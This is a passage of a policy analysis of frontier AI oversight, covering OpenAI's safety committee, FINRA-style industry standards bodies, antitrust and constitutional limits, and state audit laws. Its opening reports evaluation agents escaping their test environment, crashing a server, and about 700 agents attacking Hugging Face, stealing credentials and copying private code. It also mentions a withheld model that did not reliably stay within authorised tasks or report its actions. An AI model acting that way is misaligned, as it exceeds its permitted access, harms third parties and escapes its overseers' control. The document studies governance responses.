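2. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
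3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
4. Over a weekend in mid-July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code.
5. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

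Somebody with the authority to stop the evaluations could have prevented the attack at several of these points. No public record shows that the committee knew about the earlier escapes or that anybody asked it whether to resume. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. On 3 August, fifteen other attorneys general wrote to Altman at OpenAI, asking him to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their letter did not mention the committee.

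OpenAI made several decisions in the following weeks in which the committee might have had a part.

| Decision | What OpenAI did | Public record of the committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| August pause | Kept many training and testing tasks on hold until they met stricter security rules, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August | None |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, early September | Released a model that it had classed as having critical cyber capabilities | The committee reportedly has the final say on releases, but there is no published decision |
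| Late September pause | Paused development again over safety concerns | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Withheld a model that it had planned to release in October | None |

In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, Сизов (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra. If that is right, the committee must have allowed Astra's release, though it has not said why. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

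The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like a use of the power to halt, but OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have insisted on the decision, or managers may have made it first and the committee agreed. Managers may also have expected a refusal and never asked. The committee would then have influenced the result without acting, which is how a power to halt should usually work, but outsiders would see no sign of it.

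### The September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain published its review in early September, before Christiano's appointment. Lawyers and policy specialists at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote it. They checked 20 commitments against public information and rated 5 as compliant, 8 as presumed compliant and 3 as potentially noncompliant. The other 4 were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. "Presumed" usually means that they found no sign of a breach, so the 13 favourable ratings offer only limited reassurance.

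Two of the three potential breaches directly concern the committee. The authors doubt that OpenAI considered only its mission when it let the evaluations continue after repeated escapes. They also doubt that the foundation has received the resources it needs for oversight. The third concerns the independence of the company's directors. The authors rated the power to halt as compliant because of Kolter's testimony. They rated the approval right only as presumed compliant because OpenAI has said nothing about the contract.

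The first doubt is hard to settle because a careful company can misjudge a test environment without thinking about profit, and nobody can tell from the public evidence what anyone's reasons were. The criticism about resources is stronger, since OpenAI could answer it just by naming the staff who work for the committee.

The review also criticises the Preparedness Framework, the standard OpenAI uses to judge its models. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, so it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. It was supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any such model existed, but OpenAI classed Astra as critical before writing them. Clause 11 lets the committee go beyond the framework's thresholds, but members who do so without a written standard will find it harder to defend refusing a release. OpenAI had already promised in August to update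 the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Christiano's appointment dealt with one of the review's criticisms, the lack of a second director, but the foundation's announcement did not mention the group. The review had also asked OpenAI to use the first annual mission report required by the agreements to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee had used its power, and what the committee knew about the incidents.

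### The case for and against a power to halt

The economic argument for such a power is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its model may do. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer $500 million in profit and costs the public $200 million, because people get a useful product later. An accident would do $50 billion of harm, and the developer would pay for a tenth of it. If the delay lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, it saves the developer an expected $100 million, which is less than the $500 million it gives up by waiting. For the public, the same delay prevents an expected $1 billion of harm at a cost of $200 million.

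| | Developer | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a month's delay | $500 million | $200 million |
| Harm borne if there is an accident | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Smallest fall in risk that justifies the delay | 10 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

With these invented figures, if a delay would lower the risk by between 0.4 and 10 points, the developer would go ahead with the release, but a body that considers only the public would stop it. Clause 8 is meant to make the committee reason like the public. The committee should also consider the benefits of a release, because in this example a delay that lowers the risk by only 0.1 points would do more harm than good.

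The power to halt a release also helps a body get information, because managers who need its approval have a reason to answer its questions quickly. The delays that followed the committee's requests for data suggest that this happens at OpenAI.

A halt to a release can come too late, as it would have for the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. This is a good argument for extending the power to training and internal use, though the body would then have to make decisions more often and need full-time staff.

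Delay can also make people less safe. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, so a long halt might leave defenders exposed to attackers who have a rival's model. That is a reason to allow a limited release to defenders, which a committee could order as a safety measure, but it doesn't justify releasing the model to everyone at once.

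A more practical worry is that the members will rarely dare to use the power. The drawbacks of halting a release are visible within days, but nobody sees an accident that was prevented, so a committee may look foolish even when it was right to stop a model. Frequent short delays could help, because staff and investors would get used to them and the members would not have to reserve the power for one major confrontation like that of November 2023.

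The drafters of a new charter could require the company to get the body's approval before it trains, tests or releases a model above a stated capability level, and treat the body's silence as a refusal. They could also require the body to publish each decision within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under such a rule, the public would know whether OpenAI's committee had approved Astra or had any part in shelving its successor.

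A more basic objection is that no private organisation should decide whether a dangerous model reaches the public. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that the company shouldn't make that decision. Giving the decision to a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent only partly answers this objection, because the public can't choose or remove the committee's members. The committee also has no power over OpenAI's rivals.

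## Setting up one standards body for many developers

OpenAI's committee can hold back an OpenAI model, but Google or Anthropic could release a similar one the same week. One body with authority over all the leading developers would address this problem. Most people who proposed such a body in 2026 took as their example the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

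### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit funded largely by fees from its more than 3,000 member brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA's authority over a broker has five parts.

1. *Membership.* Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
2. *Rules.* FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them take effect only after the SEC approves them. The SEC can also change or delete a rule itself.
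3. *Examinations.* FINRA's staff inspect firms' records, and a firm under investigation must hand over documents and answer questions.
4. *Penalties.* FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar a person from the industry. In 2021, for example, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million.
5. *Appeals.* A firm can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA can enforce its other powers because it can expel members. A broker that refuses to open its records or pay a fine can lose its membership, and without membership it can't lawfully deal with the public. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. He calls such a body a self-regulatory organisation, though FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

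### Which of these powers need a statute

AI companies could copy FINRA's committees and procedures by signing a contract, but they couldn't copy the law behind them.

| FINRA's power | What the law adds | What a voluntary copy would have |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A broker can't do business with the public unless it joins | Companies join if they like, and leave if they like |
| Rules | The SEC approves the rules, and they bind every member | Members promise one another to follow the rules |
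| Examinations | A broker that refuses one can lose its right to trade | Examiners see what the contract entitles them to see |
| Fines | A broker that won't pay has to give up its business | A developer that won't pay can resign |
| Expulsion | The firm has to stop dealing with the public | The developer loses a badge and carries on |
| Appeals | The SEC can overturn a penalty, and a court can review the SEC | Members have only the appeal they agreed on, such as arbitration |

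If developers can resign, the body cannot collect a fine larger than membership is worth to them. Suppose a developer can gain $500 million by breaking a rule, and the body catches half of all violations. The fine must exceed $1 billion to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. But if membership is worth only $200 million to the developer, it will resign rather than pay. The largest fine the body can collect is $200 million, which deters only violations worth less than $100 million. A broker can be fined much more, because it would have to close to escape the fine by resigning.

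The founders of a voluntary body could raise this ceiling by having each member place a large deposit with a third party, so that the body could collect a fine without the member's cooperation. The contract could instead require a year's notice before a member leaves. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy AI only from developers that meet the body's standards, which would make leaving expensive for any company that sells to it. None of these measures would apply to a developer that never joined.

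A voluntary body could still hire experts, design tests, collect incident reports and publish its findings. These powers are useful, but most are among the weaker ones an oversight body can have.

### The constitutional limit on private regulators

If Congress does pass a law, the *private nondelegation doctrine* limits the power it can give a private organisation. The organisation can help to regulate others only if a public agency supervises it and keeps control of its decisions. Courts have considered how much control is enough in two sets of cases.

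The first concerned FINRA itself. In 2023 it accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, of violating an earlier order and began expedited proceedings to expel it, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a divided federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for requesting a review had run out. The court thought a review would mean little to a firm that had already gone out of business. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and the court let FINRA continue the rest of the proceedings. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

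The other cases concerned the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress put in charge of doping control and track safety in 2020, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its supervisor. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit appeals court struck down the law that gave the authority this role, because the FTC couldn't rewrite the authority's rules and could reject them only if they conflicted with the statute. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules.

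In 2024 the same court accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but struck down the one for enforcing them, because the authority could investigate and charge people without the FTC's approval. But the Eighth Circuit upheld the enforcement provisions that year, reasoning that the FTC could review penalties and write rules about how the authority enforced the law.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because the company only advised and a federal agency made the decisions. Anyone drafting an AI law should check how the appeals courts have ruled since then, because a design that satisfies one might fail in another. Thomas, writing in July 2026, still assumed that an agency must approve the private body's rules and that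 letting the body alone enforce them would raise constitutional problems.

The cautious design for an AI standards body would let the agency rewrite any rule, enforce the rules itself if necessary, and review the heaviest penalties before they take effect. A start-up whose only model failed the body's tests could argue, as Alpine did, that a review would be useless after it had gone bankrupt, though Google would find that argument harder to make. The law could therefore require the agency to rule on such an appeal within a couple of weeks, while the model stays off the market.

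A voluntary body largely avoids the constitutional problem, because its members have agreed to its rules and no law forces anyone to obey them. But its members are competitors, which creates a different legal problem.

### When competitors agree on safety rules

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Four years later it held another engineering society liable after volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a competing company, used its safety code to make a rival's product look dangerous. Members of an AI standards body could likewise agree to compete less or use its rules against a newcomer.

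Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing technical information about threats, flaws in models or ways to defend them to sharing cybersecurity information, which federal antitrust officials said in 2014 was unlikely to cause concern. Agreements about release dates, training spending or the pace of progress are legally riskier because companies compete on these things. Each developer can slow down on its own, but a slowdown that developers arrange together may look like an agreement to restrict output.

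Anthropic's chief executive has asked the government for what he calls a narrow waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He thinks such an arrangement could protect the leading companies. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law already allowed cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab that had a concern. Two former enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for an exemption.

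The officials may be right about incident reports, but that would not help companies that want to coordinate a pause. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The plaintiffs will have to show an actual agreement, and public statements by four executives that slowing down is a good idea are not necessarily evidence of one. A standards body with a written rule about pace would make such an agreement much easier to prove.

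The Center for AI Safety suggests that the White House accord, under which the signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, might work as the waiver. That seems doubtful, because even a formal agency interpretation can't create a new exemption from the statute, as Mondaq points out. Companies can learn from guidance what the government won't challenge, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue, and a judge would have to consider the guidance without being bound by it.

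FINRA is safer because courts have held that SEC supervision can displace antitrust law where the two conflict. A voluntary copy of FINRA would lack this protection too. Thomas proposes that Congress write an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he thinks the president could protect an early version of the body under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies.

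The founders could reduce the antitrust risk by admitting any developer that meets published criteria, keeping prices and product plans out of meetings, and letting each member choose its own release date once a model has passed the tests. Before the body adopts its first rule, they could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan.

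### Three proposals, power by power

Thomas proposed a federally supervised body for AI in April 2026 and published a detailed design in July. Google published its version, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), on 25 June. Demis Hassabis's essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, followed on 14 July. He expects AI with all human cognitive capabilities within a few years and wanted the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

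| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer with a model above a set amount of training computation, by law | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the US |
| Who supervises | A rebuilt federal testing centre | A federal agency | The US government |
| Who writes the rules | The body, with the supervisor's approval; the supervisor steps in if the body fails to act | The body | The body |
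| How it checks models | Its staff audit developers and test models, including those for internal use | It reviews companies' procedures and verifies outside audits | It tests models up to 30 days before release |
| What happens after a failed test | The developer can't deploy the model | Not clear | Nothing compulsory at first; later the model can't go on the US market |
| Who imposes penalties | The body imposes light ones, the supervisor suspensions and large fines | Not clear | Not clear |
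| Who sits on the board | A majority of independents, plus governors whom the developers elect | Independent and industry members | A majority of independents, plus industry, government and open-source members |
| Who pays | Companies that supply computing power | The industry | Mostly the industry |

Google's proposal is the hardest to classify because it is unclear how voluntary its audits would be. Walker (2026) wrote in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that the body could "set safety standards and verify independent, voluntary audits". A broker can't decline a FINRA examination, so if the audits are voluntary, Google's body would have FINRA's structure but lack one of its main powers. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, the body would oversee audits before companies release frontier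 models, which sounds stricter.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* lists FINRA, the electricity grid's reliability body, state bar associations and the American Medical Association as examples. These bodies have very different powers. In many states, lawyers have to belong to the bar to practise, whereas doctors can ignore the American Medical Association and keep their licences, which state medical boards issue. Google should say which of these examples it wants a developer's membership to resemble.

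Hassabis's plan is clearer about its final form. Testing would become compulsory once it has proved "effective and robust", and the rules would cover both American and foreign models, whether open or closed. The body would also help coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, which is the power most likely to raise antitrust questions.

The weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing, which developers could delay for years by saying that the tests were not yet robust enough. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted the practical reasons for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. The roadmap could be as simple as a fixed date on which testing becomes compulsory unless the supervising agency publishes reasons for a delay.

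A limit of "up to" 30 days would allow a developer to hand over a model the day before its release. But a full month of testing might take up much of a model's time as the newest one, which would give developers a reason to press for shorter tests. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

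### The details in Thomas's design

Thomas would start with models trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only a handful of models now on the market are above that threshold. Computation is a rough measure of danger, so a capability test would later replace the threshold. The supervisor, not the standards body, would change the threshold, because established companies would otherwise decide which rivals had to pay for testing and which got a vote.

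Self-regulators tend to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas's remedy combines two existing powers. The federal energy regulator can order the grid's reliability body to propose a standard on a given subject, but can't punish it for a poor one. The SEC can write changes into FINRA's rules. With both powers, the supervisor could request a rule on, say, the theft of model weights and set a deadline. If the body missed the deadline or sent a weak draft, the supervisor would impose its own rule, which would give developers a good reason to write one in time.

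If an examiner suspected a violation and the developer disputed it, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The rare case they couldn't settle would go to a formal hearing, and the developer could appeal the result to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Because the supervisor could also enforce the rules directly, the body would lose control of a case if it did nothing. Thomas also relies on rivalry, since each developer wants the body to enforce the rules that it finds cheaper to follow than its competitors do. That may work in some cases, but three or four companies that meet every month could also learn not to push for enforcement against one another.

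The developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had its own seat. The independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, and each new independent would need majority support from both groups. Requiring both majorities should produce governors whom the industry respects. But it would also let the industry governors block any candidate they expected to be strict, and after a few years of such vetoes, the independent seats could be filled with people unlikely to challenge the industry. It would help to have a fallback, such as letting the supervisor choose from the nominating committee's list if the two groups couldn't agree within 60 days.

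Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who would hold a licence from the body, sign off on important tests and be personally accountable. Because the licence would remain useful if they changed employers, an officer who refused to sign would risk less than someone whose career depended on a single company, though the developer would still pay the officer's salary.

Choosing a supervisor is difficult. The Trump administration reviewed a plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to put an AI body under the SEC. Bloomberg reported the plan three days after Hassabis's essay, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around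 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

That choice has become less attractive since July. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. A private body with several times the centre's money and staff could well dominate it, but the courts require the centre, as supervisor, to stay in control.

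Thomas does not rely on an agency for independence, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies instead on the private body's board, whose members the president can't remove. But the supervisor that protects the public from the industry could also put political pressure on the body, and the board is less able to resist the more control the Constitution requires the supervisor to have.

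Foreign models cause problems for all three proposals. Thomas would bar cloud companies and other US resellers from offering foreign models that the body had not certified. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to show compliance, and the supervisor could keep a public register of models that had passed. A determined individual could still download a model that had not passed. Thomas accepts this because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

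### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing is weaker than the full version of any of the three proposals, because the government has no part in it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies were in talks before Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September. The White House told them to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, and their plan for federal oversight stalled along with the draft executive order.

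The three companies decided to go ahead on their own. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays the planned tasks:

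- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could be the most useful. A promise to test a model "adequately" means little while each company decides what is adequate, and a shared definition would let outsiders see when a company had fallen short. However, companies setting the definition together could agree on one that is easy to meet.

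Members of the working group disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Some thought the federal centre lacked the resources to test models thoroughly and wanted the authority to run additional tests. An authority that only sets standards for other testers can stay small and start quickly. Running its own tests would require secure access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and people who know how to use both, but it would make the authority less dependent on what developers tell it.

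For chief executive, the group had considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice was reportedly on the shortlist for chair. Paul Christiano came up as a possible scientific adviser, although he already sits on OpenAI's safety committee. None had been publicly confirmed in a role at the time. The list mainly suggests that the companies want to be acceptable to both parties in Washington.

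The companies have said much less. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, tasks, candidates and launch date come from The Information's unnamed sources, and the companies did not immediately reply when the financial site Stocktwits asked about them. An October report that the authority had formally launched came from an unreliable website, and no known company statement supports it, so the authority was still a plan in early December 2026.

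The largest gap is that, according to Stan, nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without such powers, it would be an advisory board for three companies. A modest start would be to require each member to publish, before every release, whether the model had met the authority's standards, and to let the authority publicly correct false statements.

### The case for a private body

A private body can hire people whom a government agency can't afford. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, at which rate the federal centre's entire budget would cover ten. Congress could let an agency pay such salaries and charge the industry for them, so a private body isn't strictly necessary. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given an agency this whole combination of freedoms, while it has repeatedly given them to private bodies under public supervision.

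Private experts can also change a test faster than an agency can change a regulation, which matters when developers release models every few weeks. This advantage shrinks once the law makes the tests compulsory, because the supervisor must then approve each new rule and may have to invite public comment. A sensible compromise would be for the supervisor to approve the general standard, such as the level of biological risk a model may pose, and let the body choose the test questions.

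The industry can afford the cost, but companies that fund the body gain influence over it. If three companies each pay a third of the budget, any of them can cause a crisis by leaving. FINRA, with thousands of members, depends much less on any one firm. Thomas's levy on computing power would spread the cost among everyone who uses AI, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. But the levy needs a law, so it can't fund the Standards Authority at the start.

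A common standard would also help a developer that wants to be careful. If its rivals were members and the body could enforce the rule, the developer would no longer have to worry that one of them would gain a month by skipping the same test. This is the strongest argument for a body that covers the whole industry, but a voluntary body is least able to provide this protection because rivals can choose not to join.

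### Capture, barriers to rivals and the missing public mandate

Critics of self-regulation expect the body to go easy on the companies that pay for it, and FINRA's record gives them some support. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's count is not neutral, because it advises law firms on securities litigation, and it used only public information. But Bennett used to run the department he is criticising. FINRA also has a federal supervisor and a public majority on its board, and a voluntary AI body might have neither.

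Supporters can reply that government agencies get captured too, and that a supervised private body at least has two sets of people watching each other. This reply works for Thomas's design but not for the Standards Authority, which has no supervisor.

Smaller companies have a different fear, that the leading labs will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, agreed that AI needs guardrails but accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The leading labs do have a commercial motive. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are now only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who campaigns against concentrated economic power, told the site that many of the labs' views on safety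 were genuine but that their position was vulnerable.

Thomas replies that complying costs very little compared with training a frontier model. That is probably true for a company such as Cohere if it trains one. It is less convincing for a small business that runs someone else's open-weight model and would have to pay for safety tests under his plan. He does suggest, however, that the public could pay for testing the models on the register. The founders could answer much of Gomez's complaint by giving smaller developers and open-source groups seats before writing the first standards.

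Nobody elected the three companies to decide how much risk the public should accept. Robinson called self-policing "no substitute for hard law". OpenAI seemed to agree in June, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argued that the world needed more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. A reasonable defence of the Standards Authority is that the companies asked for public oversight and did not get it, and that waiting for Congress would leave them with no common standard. Kahn thought a body like FINRA might not be the best model but could be the closest thing available under the current administration.

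That defence is weaker if public alternatives are achievable. In November 2026 members of Congress presented a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act. A report for California's governor recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The incoming governor has said he will start working on the recommendations in January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought federal legislation within months was unlikely but not hopeless, and considered the states more promising.

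The companies could use their new body to argue that none of these laws is necessary. They could make that harder by writing into its charter that it will accept a public supervisor as soon as a law provides one, and that its members won't cite its existence as a reason to oppose such a law.

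## Giving outside auditors a mandate

The planned Standards Authority may set qualifications for auditors, but a law or a pledge can give auditors a mandate before it does. An auditor with a mandate may inspect a developer and report what it finds, but someone else decides how to respond. This is the narrowest form of limited authority. An auditor that makes a mistake can embarrass a developer, but it can't stop a model or dismiss a director. For the same reason, an audit changes little unless somebody with more power acts on the report.

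### One audit in Illinois, step by step

Illinois has the most complete mandate so far. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires independent audits for any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

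From 1 January 2028 each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Each developer must also hire an auditor every year.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff won't use a new model widely until a team has tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. In 2028, managers let 2,000 engineers use a new model for six weeks, even though the team hasn't finished testing it. Under the Act, the audit would go like this.

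1. *Appointment.* The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. *Access.* The auditor may see all materials it reasonably needs, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies.
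3. *Criteria.* The auditor compares the developer's conduct with the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The early use is a deviation because the framework promised otherwise.
4. *Finding.* The report states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it.
5. *Correction.* The report can recommend, for example, that software block access to a model until the tests are complete. The developer may refuse.
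6. *Publication.* Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
7. *Sanction.* The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Breaking the framework is a violation, but ignoring the auditor's advice isn't.

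The auditor's power ends when it delivers the signed report. What happens next depends on the developer and the attorney general, because the Act lets nobody else sue. The Act provides only for penalties, so an attorney general who wanted to stop the model would have to rely on some other law.

The wording leaves several gaps. The auditor has a right to "materials", but no express right to interview employees or run the model. The Act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to the attorney general, the emergency agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but does not list the auditor. An engineer who knew about the six weeks would therefore be safer telling the attorney general. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report, which could be many months after the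 problem.

It is unclear whether the state can see the whole report. The developer must give the attorney general access "with redactions", but another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests. This suggests the drafters expected the state to have some unredacted copies. A developer with something to hide would probably rely on the first clause and provide only a redacted report.

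### California's two laws and the federal bill

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. In Congress, members of both parties introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The details here come from the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and may change, because the sponsors have since presented a revised version.

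| Mandate | Who approves the verifier | What it may see | What its finding triggers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | All materials it reasonably needs | Publication, and perhaps a lawsuit by the attorney general | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency designates expert verifiers and keeps a register of auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to show | A report to the developer; a court may consider the audit if somebody sues over harm | Rules for designation by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
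| FRONTIER Act, annual audit of large developers | Nobody | Materials, records, staff and systems | Publication, and perhaps a lawsuit by the US attorney general or a participating state | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier for very large developers | The Commerce Department | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | A report to the department with recommended corrections; the department's rules say when correction is compulsory | One year after the department licenses a verifier that has room for clients |

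California's SB 813 regulates AI auditors rather than developers. According to the text on GovBuddy, it doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier in order to develop or release a model. The state will designate as verifiers organisations that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and it can suspend them for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each verifier must report annually to the state on its methods and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer.

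An early draft went much further. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for an audit, but a lenient certifier could have profited by selling legal protection.

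Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That is fairer to injured people, but it gives developers little reason to order an audit, because a good report may help only slightly in court and the other side's lawyers could obtain a bad one. The legislature also narrowed what an audit covers. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final definition includes only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

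AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than the Illinois law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not review its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the same client. It also may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee in the previous 12 months, had a significant part in the matter under audit. An earlier version barred individual auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit, but the final law forbids this only during the audit.

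The auditor must disclose in its report any important gaps in its access. But the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state can remove a dishonest auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, and can refer the case to the attorney general. The client faces no penalty under AB 1405 for a bad audit result.

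The FRONTIER Act has two levels of oversight. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. This would include well-funded companies that still have few customers, which the Illinois law would not cover. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending would also need a licensed verifier, which would monitor them continuously and report at least every six months.

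A licensed verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. The bill also gives the verifier a reason to be strict. If a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, the department must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. A verifier that wants to keep its licence would therefore report its doubts, and might include minor ones.

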